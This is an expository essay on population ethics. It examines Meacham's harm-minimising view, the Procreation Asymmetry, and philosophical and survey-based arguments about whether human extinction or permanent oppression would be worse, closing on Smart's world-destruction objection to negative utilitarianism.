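Broome thinks such results are a reason to abandon neutrality. His main example is global warming, which he expected to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for centuries. Warming will also change how many people ever live, because those who die early have fewer descendants and mass migration affects birth rates. We had hoped to treat this change as neutral and condemn warming for the deaths. But if neutrality is greedy, a large enough change in population may cancel out the badness of the deaths, whether population rises or falls, and warming may not be bad overall. Broome calls this absurd. Almost all large policies, including those on taxes and schooling, affect population, so we could hardly call any of them good or bad.

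The problem is worse for extinction, where the change in population is as large as possible. In the massacre, a hundred present people fall from +8 to +3 and nobody lives afterwards. In Free, present people stay at +8 and a hundred later people also live at +8. Free seems clearly better than the massacre. But in a third outcome, present people are at +3 and the later people are at +20. This is plausibly better than Free, since the later people gain twelve units each and the present people lose five. Yet it is not better than the massacre, because it differs only by adding happy people, which is supposed to be neutral. Free therefore can't be better than the massacre either.

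Defenders can still say that the massacre is a terrible wrong to its victims, but on these assumptions they can't say that it makes the outcome worse than Free. Under the simplest Asymmetry, a quiet extinction at least ranked above a violent one, and the victims' losses could count against the killing. The mechanism by which greedy neutrality protects Mixed from Holtug's argument also removes this comparison.

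A defender of neutrality could answer the argument by putting an upper limit on the neutral range. If lives above +10 counted as improvements, the outcome with later people at +20 would be better than the massacre, and the argument would fail. Lowering the later people's welfare to +10 or less would not restore it, because they could then gain at most two units over Free while present people lost five. But with this limit the defender would have a reason to create very happy people, and so would be giving up part of the Asymmetry to keep the rest.

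Broome concludes that at most one level of welfare is neutral. Adding a life above that level makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. He finds this uncomfortable too, because we would have to value every effect on future population and we don't know how. Discounting later welfare would give those effects less weight, but applied to the past, it would make the thousands killed in Caesar's Gallic Wars a far greater evil than the millions killed in the Second World War.

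Broome leaves room for neutrality about responsibility. A couple might do nothing wrong by deciding against having a child, even if having one would make the world better. He suggests that we may likewise be entitled to ignore the good or bad that large policies do through their effects on population. On that view, extinction could be an immense loss of value, but it would remain an open question whether anyone had a duty to prevent it for the sake of the people who would have come later.

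## 2012 to 2020: theories that minimise harm

Broome and Mogensen disagreed about which outcomes are better than others. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham (2012) thought that question interesting only insofar as it bears on what people ought to do, and he proposed a rule for deciding that directly. An agent adds up the harm in each available outcome and may choose only an outcome with the smallest total. Under this harm-minimising view, oppressed people have a complaint that the simplest Asymmetry denied them, but only if a better future was available. The view can also require extinction even when every later life would be good.

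### Adding up the harm

To score an outcome, we go through the people who exist in it.

1. For each person, find the highest welfare they would have in any outcome the agent could bring about. An outcome in which they don't exist counts as 0. Meacham calls this highest level the person's peak.
2. Subtract the person's level in the outcome we are scoring. The difference is the harm to that person.
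3. Add up the harm to everyone who exists in the outcome.

Harm of an outcome = the sum of (peak − w) over everyone who exists in it

Here w is the person's welfare in that outcome. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm. Meacham assumes for simplicity that agents know exactly what each option would lead to.

Suppose an agent can leave two people at +10 each, or put the first at +15 and the second at 0. Their peaks, the highest welfare each could have, are +15 and +10. Leaving both at +10 does 5 units of harm, because the first person falls 5 short of their peak. The unequal option does 10, because the second person falls 10 short, so the agent must leave both at +10.

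The rule about non-existence produces the Asymmetry. If the choice is between creating nobody and creating two people, one at +5 and one at −5, the happy person is at their peak when created and so is not harmed. The unhappy person's peak is 0, the level assigned to the option where they don't exist, so creating the pair does 5 units of harm. Creating nobody does no harm, because nobody exists to be harmed. These totals would be the same if the happy person were at +500.

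### Matching people across futures

The calculation needs a rule for matching people across futures. If we match them by strict identity, the people in Oppressed would usually not exist in Free, so all of them are already at their peak and the non-identity problem returns.

Meacham starts from Parfit's case of a girl who has a child at fourteen and gives it a hard life, though one worth living. If she had waited until she was 21, she would have had a different child with a much better life. Most people say she should have waited because it would have been better for her child. Meacham proposes that we take this reaction at face value and treat the two possible children as counterparts, so they count as the same person for moral purposes. If the first child's welfare is +5 and the second's would have been +10, having the first does 5 units of harm.

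We match people who already exist with themselves. We then pair as many of the remaining people as possible, one to one, which is why Meacham calls these counterparts "saturating". If several pairings are possible, we choose the one that gives the outcome the lowest harm. For two futures of the same size, we can find this pairing by ordering the later people in each from worst off to best off and pairing those in the same position.

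In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley calls theories with this kind of matching "wide" and those that rely on identity "narrow". By this classification, Meacham's theory is a wide harm-minimising view, while Michael McDermott's earlier theory (1982) and Roberts's account of losses are narrow.

### When the oppressed have a complaint

We score the five options with present people at +8 in each. The harm depends on what else the agent could have chosen, so each row of the table describes a different choice.

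| Available options | Empty | Free | Mixed | Oppressed | Miserable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty and Mixed | 0 | – | 8 | – | – |
| Empty and Oppressed | 0 | – | – | 0 | – |
| Empty, Free and Oppressed | 0 | 0 | – | 600 | – |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 16 | 600 | 1,200 |

In a choice between Empty and Mixed, the person at −8 is 8 units below their peak of 0. The theory therefore requires the agent to choose extinction, as does the simplest Asymmetry.

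The total for Oppressed depends on whether Free is available. If Empty is the only alternative, the hundred people at +2 are as well off as they can be, so nobody has a complaint and both options are permissible. If Free is also available, each of them has a counterpart at +8 and falls 6 units short, for a total of 600, while Empty stays at 0. The threshold formula gave Oppressed 300 in both cases.

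This fits some of our judgments about blame. Parents living under slavery may have no way to give their child freedom, so the child has no complaint against them about being enslaved. A ruler who could free everyone tomorrow can choose Free, and does 600 units of harm by keeping people oppressed. The two verdicts are consistent because Meacham defines harm relative to an agent and a time.

But the complaint also disappears once Free is no longer available. Suppose one generation could have secured Free and failed to. That generation acted wrongly, but the next can choose only between Empty and Oppressed, and Oppressed now scores 0 although its people live as badly as before. Anyone who thinks that lifelong oppression is itself a reason against creating people will find this too lenient.

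Free scores 0 whenever it is available, so an agent who has to avoid Oppressed can choose Free instead of ending humanity. Extinction becomes the only permissible choice when every available populated future does some harm.

### Why the other options matter

Adding Free makes Oppressed impermissible but leaves Empty permissible, although neither of those two options has changed. This appears to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the decision-theory principle that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available.

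Meacham mentions Roberts's answer that a full description of an outcome includes what else the agent could have done, so the outcome is not the same when the options differ. He concedes that this makes the principle empty, because no outcome could then appear in two different choices. His main defence is that we need to reject the principle anyway, and he argues for this using three populations from Parfit's mere-addition paradox.

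| Population | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Small | ten people at +10 |
| Enlarged | ten people at +10 and ten at +5 |
| Equalised | twenty people at +9 |

In a choice between Small and Enlarged, both seem permissible. Equalised seems better than Enlarged, and Small seems better than Equalised. No fixed ranking fits all three judgments, but the harm-minimising view produces each of them. When only Small and Enlarged are available, both have a harm score of 0. Enlarged scores 40 against Equalised's 10, and Equalised scores 10 against Small's 0. When all three are available, Small scores 0, Enlarged 40 and Equalised 10, so only Small is permissible.

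Meacham proves that anyone who accepts the three judgments, and thinks some option is always permissible, has to let verdicts depend on the available options. This strongly supports such dependence in general, but it doesn't show that harm-minimisation makes verdicts depend on the options in the right way, a claim that is harder to defend.

### Destroying the planet

The harm-minimising view counts present people's losses in full, so the massacre of a hundred present people does 500 units of harm. The number of present people limits how large this kind of harm can be, but the harm in a populated future grows with its population. Sixty-three later people at −8 would outweigh the massacre.

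Koehler (2021), in *Critical summary of Meacham's "Person-affecting views and saturating counterpart relations"*, gives an example of this on a planetary scale. The summary, written for colleagues at 80,000 Hours, quotes Greaves as calling Meacham's theory the best she had seen in a person-affecting spirit. In Koehler's example, a council of nuclear powers in 2100 is deciding whether to destroy all life on Earth by bombing it. If it does, six billion living people will lose 20 units each and another billion will lose 9 units each, a total harm of 129 billion units. If the council spares the planet, about eleven trillion people will live later. Ten trillion of them will have good lives and one trillion will be at −1, so sparing the planet does a trillion units of harm, nearly eight times as much as bombing it. Meacham's theory therefore requires the council to bomb the planet, however good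 the other ten trillion lives would be.

Koehler calls the numbers silly and made up, and their rate of one miserable life in eleven is high. But a long future gives the same result at a much lower rate. Thornley describes a future in which ten billion people live in each century for a billion years, a total of a hundred quadrillion people. At Holtug's rate of one in 100,000, a trillion of them would be miserable. If each were at −1, the harm would again be a trillion units.

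Meacham replied in the comments on Koehler's post that our reaction to the case is confused because it involves killing people against their will and destroying species and works of art. A defender could add a right not to be killed, since Meacham allows that a theory of welfare may need to make room for rights. That right would rule out the bombing, but not an extinction without killing in which the seven billion living people each lost one unit from having no successors, because the harm would be seven billion units against a trillion.

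### When every life is good

The arguments from Sikora, Holtug and Koehler all depended on some people being miserable. Michelle Hutchinson, who reviewed Koehler's summary, noticed that the harm-minimising view can favour extinction even if nobody would be miserable. Suppose two people could exist later, and the agent can either make them equally well off or give one much more than the other.

| Option | First person | Second person | Harm |
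|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 5 | 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Uneven | 2 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Nobody | never exists | never exists | 0 |

The first person's peak is 5 and the second's is 9. In Level, the second person falls 4 units short of their peak, and in Uneven, the first falls 3 short. Both futures contain only good lives, and either would score 0 if it were the only alternative to Nobody. With all three options available, the agent must create nobody.

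This is a more serious problem for the view than Koehler's case. Victim-based theorists expect miserable lives to count against a future, and many accept the consequences. Here each future is ruled out because somebody with a good life could have had a better one. The only permissible way to avoid that complaint is to ensure that the person never lives, which few people with good lives would regard as a remedy.

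The problem also affects Free. Suppose the agent could instead choose a future with 99 later people at +7 and one at +9. Free then scores 1, because one of its people has a counterpart at +9. The alternative scores 99, and Empty scores 0. Free becomes impermissible, even though all hundred of its people flourish, because one of them could have had one more unit at the expense of the other 99.

More generally, if present people fare equally well whatever happens, a future of good lives is permissible only if nobody in it has a better-off counterpart in any other available future. A choice between two tax systems or two ways of paying for schools could easily leave no future that meets this condition. Present people's interest in having successors offers some protection against this result. If survival raised a hundred present people from +8 to +9, Empty would do 100 units of harm and Free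 would be permissible again. But the harm from trade-offs among billions of later people could outweigh that benefit.

Meacham had already discussed a small case with this structure, which he credits to James Patten. Two people could have welfare levels of 5 and 10, or of 6 and 9, or never exist. Each populated option does one unit of harm, so creating nobody is obligatory. Meacham grants that this looks odd, and suggests that we are wrongly carrying over our verdicts from simpler choices. Either populated option would be permissible if it were the only alternative to creating nobody, so we assume that both remain permissible when all three are available.

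Meacham supports this with another case, in which the two people could be at 5 and 10, at 10 and 20, or never exist. Creating them at 5 and 10 would be permissible if the only alternative were creating nobody, but it is clearly wrong when both could have had twice as much. So a verdict from a two-option choice doesn't always hold when a third option is added. But here one future is better for both people, whereas in Patten's case neither future is better for everyone. Meacham's comparison explains why adding a better option can make another option wrong, but not why two good options should each make the other wrong.

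Hutchinson thought that Meacham's matching of counterparts caused this problem. Meacham replied that it also arises without matching, and gave an example in which three people could have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, all have 2, or never exist. If the same three people would exist in both populated futures, each does one unit of harm. He is right that counterparts aren't necessary for the problem, but they make it far more common, because almost any large policy changes who is born. On a narrow view, two futures with entirely different people, all with good lives, would both score 0.

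Giving up comparisons among people who don't exist yet would avoid the problem. But Meacham points out that it would then be permissible for parents to have a child and give them a life barely worth living, even if they could have given the same child a great life without making anyone worse off.

### Do real choices have this form?

In his 2012 paper, Meacham argued that the extinction objection fails in most realistic cases. Whether or not a couple have a child, the effects of their choice spread and eventually change which other people exist, and some of those people may be miserable. Meacham saw no reason to expect more harm from having a child than from not having one.

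This is a good reply about a single couple, since other people will go on having children either way, but it fails for a last generation deciding whether anyone will come after it. If nobody does, there are no later people to affect, and the two sides no longer balance. Koehler makes this point by moving from the decision to have a child to the decision to end the world.

Meacham stated his theory for choices without risk, but he mentions measuring harm by a person's expected welfare as one natural way to extend it. A child with a very small risk of misery would then still count as having a good life, so having the child would do no harm. Applied to a whole population, this measure would remove much of the theory's tendency to favour extinction, because everybody's prospects can be good even when it is certain that some lives will turn out badly.

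Koehler suggests a different answer to Hutchinson, that real choices never offer three options. Perhaps an agent only ever decides whether to do a particular thing, and can consider something else if they decline. The agent would compare Level with Nobody, and perhaps later Uneven with Nobody, and would find every option harmless.

But a legislature with two bills before it can pass either one or neither, and splitting this into separate decisions merely to avoid an awkward result is artificial. Koehler adds that this answer would undermine Meacham's treatment of Parfit's paradox, which depends on a genuine choice among three populations. It would also deprive the oppressed of their complaint against any agent who faced only Oppressed and Empty at one moment, even if that agent could have chosen Free a moment earlier. And it doesn't help with the bombing, which involved only two options.

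### Accepting the verdict

Several commenters on Koehler's post thought an unwelcome implication was a poor reason to reject a theory. One of them, a supporter of the total view, argued that if the rationale for Meacham's theory is convincing, it is correct that everyone should stop existing. The total view has a similar implication if suffering outweighs happiness once we include wild animals. Impossibility theorems also show that no theory of population can satisfy all our intuitions about cases, so the commenter thought we should judge theories by the reasons behind them.

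Koehler conceded that disliking an implication isn't a valid argument against it, but was more confident about some verdicts than about any of the reasons offered for the theories. This is reasonable, because a theorem proving that we must give up some intuitions doesn't show which ones, and many people would reject almost any premise about harm before accepting that a council should bomb the planet.

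The commenters' argument also works better for some parts of the theory than for others. That an empty future has no victims is a rationale people can find convincing on its own, but the rules for matching counterparts are harder to defend this way. Another commenter asked why someone who thinks things can be good or bad only for particular individuals should care about counterparts, and Koehler observed that a person's counterpart may have nothing in common with them. Meacham himself defends the matching rules partly by arguing that they give plausible verdicts, so he can't dismiss Hutchinson's verdict merely because it is an intuition about a case.

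When asked whether he thought ensuring extinction was obligatory, Meacham wrote that he had no firm view about which theory was right and was sometimes drawn to the total view.

### Letting good lives justify bad ones

In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Thomas (2019) noticed the same pressure towards extinction. In one example, Adam lives at +10 whatever happens, and an agent can add Eve and Cain with good lives along with Abel at −1. Only Abel has a complaint, so a theory that minimises complaints forbids adding the three.

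Thomas's answer uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. Eve's and Cain's good lives may justify creating the group without requiring anyone to create it, so the agent may choose either Empty or Mixed, and people remain free not to have children. The difficulty is limiting what good lives can justify. Thomas notes that if they can justify Abel's misery, they may also justify imposing burdens on people who already exist.

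Other philosophers have tried to repair harm-minimisation by asking which complaints are reasonable. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, review two of these attempts. They call Hutchinson's kind of case the Problem of Improvable Life Avoidance and trace the discussion to an example Jacob Ross published in 2015.

McDermott proposed in 2019 that a person can reasonably object to an option only if some alternative would be better for them and do less total harm. Suppose the same two people would exist in Level and Uneven. The first person can't reasonably object to Uneven, because Level does 4 units of harm and Uneven only 3. Uneven is therefore permissible, and so is creating nobody. This solves Hutchinson's problem but not Koehler's. The miserable trillion can still object to sparing the planet, since bombing it would be better for them and do less total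 harm.

Joe Horton's 2021 theory adds two conditions for an objection to be reasonable. The first is that the alternative must give more total welfare to the people who exist in the chosen outcome. The objection of the person at −8 in Mixed fails this condition, because Empty would take away the 784 units that the later people have between them. The miserable minority's objection in Koehler's case fails it too, so the council may spare the planet. The second condition is that the alternative must contain more welfare overall. Nobody can therefore reasonably object to the available future with the highest total, so extinction is never the only permissible choice when present people are unaffected and some future would have positive total welfare.

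Horton's theory still rules out some good futures. In *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, Thornley considers a choice between Amy existing alone at welfare 1, Amy and Bobby both existing at 49, and Bobby existing alone at 100. Bobby can object to the second option because he would be better off in the third. The theory therefore permits leaving Amy at 1 but forbids giving both of them 49, which is hard to accept.

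Campbell and Kaczmarek prove that this problem affects every theory on which an option is permissible if it harms nobody. Here, a person is harmed if they are worse off than they could have been, or if they have a bad life and need not have existed.

| Option | Ella | Each member of the group |
|---|---|---|
| First | −9 | never exists |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | −10 | 1,000 |

If only the first and third options are available, the first harms nobody, so the third isn't required. Adding the second option shouldn't make the third required, since the third is even worse for Ella than the first. But with the second option available, the first seems wrong, because it leaves the only person who exists with a bad life when everyone could have had a good one. If the group is large enough, the second option seems wrong too, because each member gets 999 units less than they could have had. Together,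 these judgments imply that no option is permissible, so we must either give up one of them or accept that an agent can have no permissible choice.

Campbell and Kaczmarek think that the least objectionable solution may be to accept the second option, however many people fall short. One could defend this by giving the welfare of people who will exist anyway absolute priority over how good the newcomers' lives are, provided those lives are worth living. To illustrate the drawback, they imagine Josie, who will exist in any case. She could live alone at a welfare level of 100, live at 101 with a group of newcomers at 1, or live at 99 with the newcomers also at 99. The priority rule requires choosing 101 for Josie and 1 for the newcomers. A present generation that followed this rule would have to leave all its descendants with lives barely worth living whenever that made the generation itself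 slightly better off.

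## 2012 to 2022: whether extinction is bad for other reasons

Meacham's harm-minimising view, like the simplest Asymmetry, scores outcomes by welfare alone. Its defenders can therefore answer the extinction objection without changing the theory, by holding that it is right about welfare but that extinction is worse than a good future for some other reason, such as the loss of human culture. A reader who recoils from Holtug's last generation may then be reacting to this other loss, and if so, the reaction is poor evidence about how happy and miserable lives compare.

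### The deity's extra pair

Meacham argued in his 2012 paper that extinction cases bring in assumptions about what the population wants, feelings about a right to procreate, and the belief that the survival of the species is valuable in itself. Knutsson adds that someone who finds extinction worse may be rejecting Holtug's restriction to welfare rather than the Asymmetry. Many environmentalists care whether an animal species survives without thinking that every additional happy member improves the world, and people could feel the same way about humanity.

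Meacham proposed a replacement case in which a deity can create either of two worlds, both full of well-off people whose descendants will continue indefinitely. One world has two extra people, one extremely happy and the other with a life only just not worth living. The harm-minimising view requires the deity to leave the pair out, and Meacham no longer found this verdict intuitively mistaken.

The case removes extinction, but it also changes the ratio of happy to miserable people. Holtug's repopulated Earth has 99,999 happy people for each miserable one, while the deity's pair has one of each. Knutsson suggests that the deity could add 100,000 happy people instead of one, which makes the case a much harder test of the Asymmetry. Also, if the background population lasts forever, both worlds contain infinite happiness, so even the total view gives no clear reason to add the pair.

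Knutsson offers two further tests, in which humanity dies out whatever happens. In Extinction Sooner or Later, the last hundred or so people either have no children or have descendants for another ten generations, after which nobody wants children. Everyone has a good life, and the extra generations produce no great art or substantial new knowledge. Knutsson admits that readers might still care about how long the species lasts. Extinction of Fewer or More therefore fixes the date of extinction at ten generations from now and varies only whether the population until then is 100 or 200.

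These are good tests of whether happy lives improve an outcome, but they contain no miserable people. On the simplest Asymmetry, the two outcomes in each test tie, so its defenders don't have to prefer the smaller population. Adding one bad life restores the difficulty. Suppose that over the ten generations the larger population has 1,999 people at +8 and one at −8, while the smaller has 1,000 people at +8. The simplest Asymmetry now ranks the smaller population higher. This result is less startling than a preference for extinction, and that supports Meacham's charge. But many people will still think it wrong to forgo almost a thousand flourishing lives to avoid one bad one, so the charge probably explains some of the resistance to Holtug's case, but not all of it.

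### How much survival would have to be worth

Suppose that humanity's survival is worth V units, apart from anyone's welfare. On the simplest Asymmetry, Mixed then ranks above Empty if V is greater than 8. For a future with N descendants, of whom one in 100,000 is at −8, the condition is:

V > 8N / 100,000

If V is fixed at a million, extinction becomes better again once there are more than 12.5 billion descendants. V could grow with the population, but then it would closely resemble the value that the Asymmetry denies to happy lives. If V grew with humanity's achievements instead, it would at least give a separate reason to want a long future.

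Survival could also take absolute priority over welfare, but then it would rank above extinction even if everyone were miserable. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, finds it implausible to deny that extinction now is better than a million years of lives not worth living. He takes this to count against the idea that extinction is intrinsically bad. Extinction could be intrinsically bad and still be better than a greater evil, so his point doesn't refute that idea, but it does make absolute priority very hard to defend. The value of survival has to be large enough to make good futures rank above extinction, but not so large that Miserable does too.

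### Humanity's own value

Frick, who explained the Asymmetry through conditional reasons, also proposed a value of this kind in a 2017 paper. According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Frick thinks extinction is wrong because of what it means for humanity as a whole, not because of its effect on any individual. He appeals to humanity's "final value", meaning its value for its own sake. He can therefore deny that we have a reason to create a happy person for that person's sake and still hold that we have a reason to keep humanity going.

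Whether this favours survival under permanent oppression depends on what has the value. If it is the existence of the species, Oppressed preserves that value as fully as Free does, and so does Miserable, though the misery might outweigh it. If it is what human beings can do, such as science, art and friendship, the answer depends largely on what the regime allows. A permanent tyranny that suppressed these abilities completely would preserve very little of the value, even if its subjects were glad to be alive, whereas a temporary one would leave people a chance to use them again.

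In *A good exit*, Handfield doubts that a species lasting longer is good in itself. He compares two histories containing equally good lives. In one, a population the size of New York City's dies out fairly soon, and in the other, a population the size of the English town of Swindon's lasts much longer. He sees no reason to prefer either. If he is right, anyone who combines the Asymmetry with the view that humanity has final value faces a serious problem. Humanity has already existed for a long time, so if neither more happy lives nor more time adds anything, it is unclear what survival would add. Frick's best answer is probably that people have reason to preserve a valuable thing once it exists, as they do with a great painting, even if nobody can say how much better each further century makes the world.

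### Why the living need successors

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler based the case for survival on what people value now. As Handfield explains, Scheffler argued that our reaction to the prospect of imminent extinction shows how much the value of ordinary activities depends on later people who value similar things. Scheffler also argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. A scientist who starts a project that will take a century, for example, needs someone to finish it. The philosopher James Lenman compares the loss to that of people who planned to have children and discover that they can't.

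Living people suffer this loss, so a victim-based theory can count it without recognising any value beyond welfare. The five options set it aside by keeping present people at +8 throughout. Handfield's model shows what happens without that stipulation:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here wᵢ is the well-being of generation i, and n is the number of generations that humanity lasts. The private goods pᵢ are those that generation i both produces and enjoys. The shared goods sᵢ(n) come from later generations continuing its projects, and they can be negative. Handfield suggests that if our descendants commit vicious injustices, their disgrace might make our lives less valuable.

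Suppose present people have private goods worth 6. Free would continue their projects and add 2, for a total of 8, while Empty would add nothing and leave them at 6. If the tyranny in Oppressed destroyed everything they cared about, it might subtract 1, leaving them at 5 and giving them reason to prefer extinction. But if its subjects secretly kept up the old science and literature, Oppressed might add 1, for a total of 7, and present people would have reason to prefer it to Empty.

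On this account survival is valuable to present people mainly when their successors carry on what they value. Handfield thinks that a generation with practices hateful to us might not count as our cultural descendants at all, in which case our culture would already be extinct. (He considers so sharp a break between generations improbable.)

The account can also favour survival in a terrible form. Some generation must be the last, but each can escape this loss by creating another. The new generation can't say that it would otherwise have been better off. If its lives are wretched but it carries on the old projects, those now alive have a reason to create it, although the outcome is worse from an impartial view. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict and expects it to arise eventually, when the Sun dies or the universe runs down and good lives become impossible. A theory that counts only present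 people's need for successors would then recommend Miserable.

### Principles nobody could reject

In 2017, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to human extinction. On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as a burden it places on them, so they can't appeal to the value of the species or the total happiness in the universe. As Beard and Kaczmarek report, Finneron-Burns argues that a principle permitting us not to create a person burdens nobody, because a person we don't create never exists. She therefore argues that extinction is wrong because of its effects on people who do exist, such as early death.

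This provides no objection to a quiet extinction that leaves present people as well off as before. It may even count against Mixed if contractualists judge complaints by how lives turn out, because only the person at −8 has a complaint. Contractualists who compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up may not be able to defend Mixed by citing present people's need for successors either. If each present person would lose only one unit in Empty, the person at −8 would still have the strongest complaint.

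Contractualism clearly condemns the rulers in Oppressed, but it gives less guidance on whether people should have descendants who will live under them.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply with an idea from Parfit's last paper, that existing can be good for someone without being *better* for them than never existing. If we create a happy person, that person is glad to be alive. Beard and Kaczmarek think this gives the person a reason to reject a principle that permits us to choose the future without them, because that choice would fail to benefit them, even though it would not burden them.

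Finneron-Burns's second argument is that existence is a precondition of having interests, not an interest itself. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people's interest is in the kind of life they would have. A miserable life is against the interests of the person living it, even though that person has interests only because they exist, so a happy life can likewise be in someone's interests. Finneron-Burns also objects that if possible people had claims, almost everything we do would be wrong, because it prevents somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest giving these claims less weight than existing people's claims to be better off. This avoids that conclusion but does not settle how much less weight they should get, which is crucial when humanity's survival would make existing people worse off.

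The reply shows that contractualists don't have to ignore possible people. But it abandons the half of the Asymmetry about happy lives rather than adding a separate value to the Asymmetry. It also favours survival under permanent oppression as long as the oppressed people have lives worth living, since existing at +2 is good for them. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments can't force a contractualist to accept this.

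### Survey evidence on extinction

Meacham's charge is partly a claim about psychology, so surveys can help test it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80 per cent or the one from 80 per cent to everyone. Those who chose the second judged extinction uniquely bad.

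The main studies had 1,251 British and 855 American participants. Each saw one of five versions of the question.

| Version | British participants judging extinction uniquely bad | American participants judging extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
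| Utopia if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect the future. The British results for the sterility version, which is closest to Empty because nobody dies, fit this explanation, but the increase among Americans was not statistically significant. The zebra result also fits Knutsson's suggestion that people value a species' survival for its own sake.

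The utopia version described a very long future without war, crime or sadness, but it also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the basic version did not mention. The increase from 23 to 77 per cent could therefore reflect concern for future happiness, concern for culture, or both, which is the confusion Meacham complained about.

More recent surveys also find that people have several reasons for thinking extinction bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143. In each sample, between 66 and 70 per cent said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, between 21 and 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good. The reasons Americans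 endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, but on average they thought extinction would be bad even without it.

### Survey evidence on happy and unhappy lives

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested the Asymmetry more directly in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) by asking Americans what percentage of a world's population would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't.

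The first study, with 474 participants, described the happy people as feeling as if they were falling in love and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured. The average answer was about 76 per cent happy. Another study used a scale from −100 to +100, and the average was 72 per cent when both happiness and suffering were extreme and 65 per cent when both were mild. In a third study, 278 participants were told that mild happiness and mild suffering were equally intense. The average fell to 62 per cent, and the most common answer was 51 per cent.

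On the simplest Asymmetry, by contrast, no percentage of happy people makes a world better than an empty one, and any percentage below 100 makes it worse. The average participant gave suffering extra weight but would still have ranked Mixed well above Empty, because 99 per cent of the later people in Mixed are happy. The participants were also stricter than greedy neutrality, under which nearly half the population can be miserable before extinction becomes better.

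A defender of Meacham could object that these questions still compare a world with no world. Caviola and colleagues also asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "equally good", participants rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.08. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. Because this question did not involve extinction, the answers are better evidence against the Asymmetry than those to any of the extinction questions.

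Another 369 participants rated adding a happy person 5.64 on average in an empty world but only 4.74 in a world of ten billion. Adding an unhappy person also mattered less in the more populous world. Meacham's endless population may therefore have weakened readers' reactions to the extra pair for reasons unrelated to removing extinction.

Participants may not have answered the question as the researchers intended. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, doubts that they considered only the added person's welfare, because people find it very hard to ignore how a new life affects parents and society. This worry is fair for any survey on population, but less so for the version with an empty world, where there was nobody else to affect. In an *Unjournal* evaluation of the study, Bruers has only weak confidence in the result because he expects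 people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between.

Changing the question produces very different answers. In a pilot study, 172 participants said how many happy lives would justify pushing a button to create a world in which some people suffered. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* puts the answer at roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Mixed falls just short of that ratio, while Holtug's repopulated Earth easily exceeds it. People may require a higher ratio to create a world than to judge it better than nothing.

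*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry found in the surveys to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for the world's population. A person who accepted that total might prefer Empty to the world as it is. But the calculation requires choosing a point on the scale below which lives count as bad, and a different choice could change the result. In the surveys, researchers asked about imaginary people they had already labelled happy or unhappy, so the answers don't show where that point should be.

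Surveys also can't establish whether happy lives make up for someone else's misery, since most people could be mistaken. But they do weaken any argument that relies on the Asymmetry being common sense, as McMahan thought it was. In a 2019 study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, only 15 per cent of participants thought a future child's misery mattered to a couple's decision about having the child but its happiness did not. Nearly 75 per cent thought both mattered.

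This evidence is much less informative about tyranny. Schubert and colleagues described a utopia but no dystopia, and a person who prefers utopia to extinction may still prefer extinction to permanent oppression. Caviola and colleagues came closer by asking about a civilisation that would last for millions of years with every member unhappy. The median answer for its ideal population was 100, not zero. Some participants may have wanted even a miserable humanity to survive, but others may not have realised that they could answer zero, and the question did not specify whether other human populations existed elsewhere.

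## Suffering-focused views and the world-destruction argument

Most participants in the surveys by Caviola and colleagues thought that enough happy people could make up for unhappy ones. Some philosophers deny that any number of happy people could do this. They hold suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Under the strictest such view, negative utilitarianism, people's only duty is to minimise suffering. Critics have argued since the 1950s that this implies people should destroy the world if they can do so painlessly.

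### The benevolent world-exploder

Karl Popper proposed aiming at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with the case of a ruler who has a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian ruler would therefore have a duty to use it, an act Smart considered wicked.

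Smart drew similar conclusions about ordinary murder. A painless killing would benefit the victim, who would escape years of toothache and illness. The grief of relatives and the risk of social disorder would count against it, but the state could limit the disorder by licensing murders.

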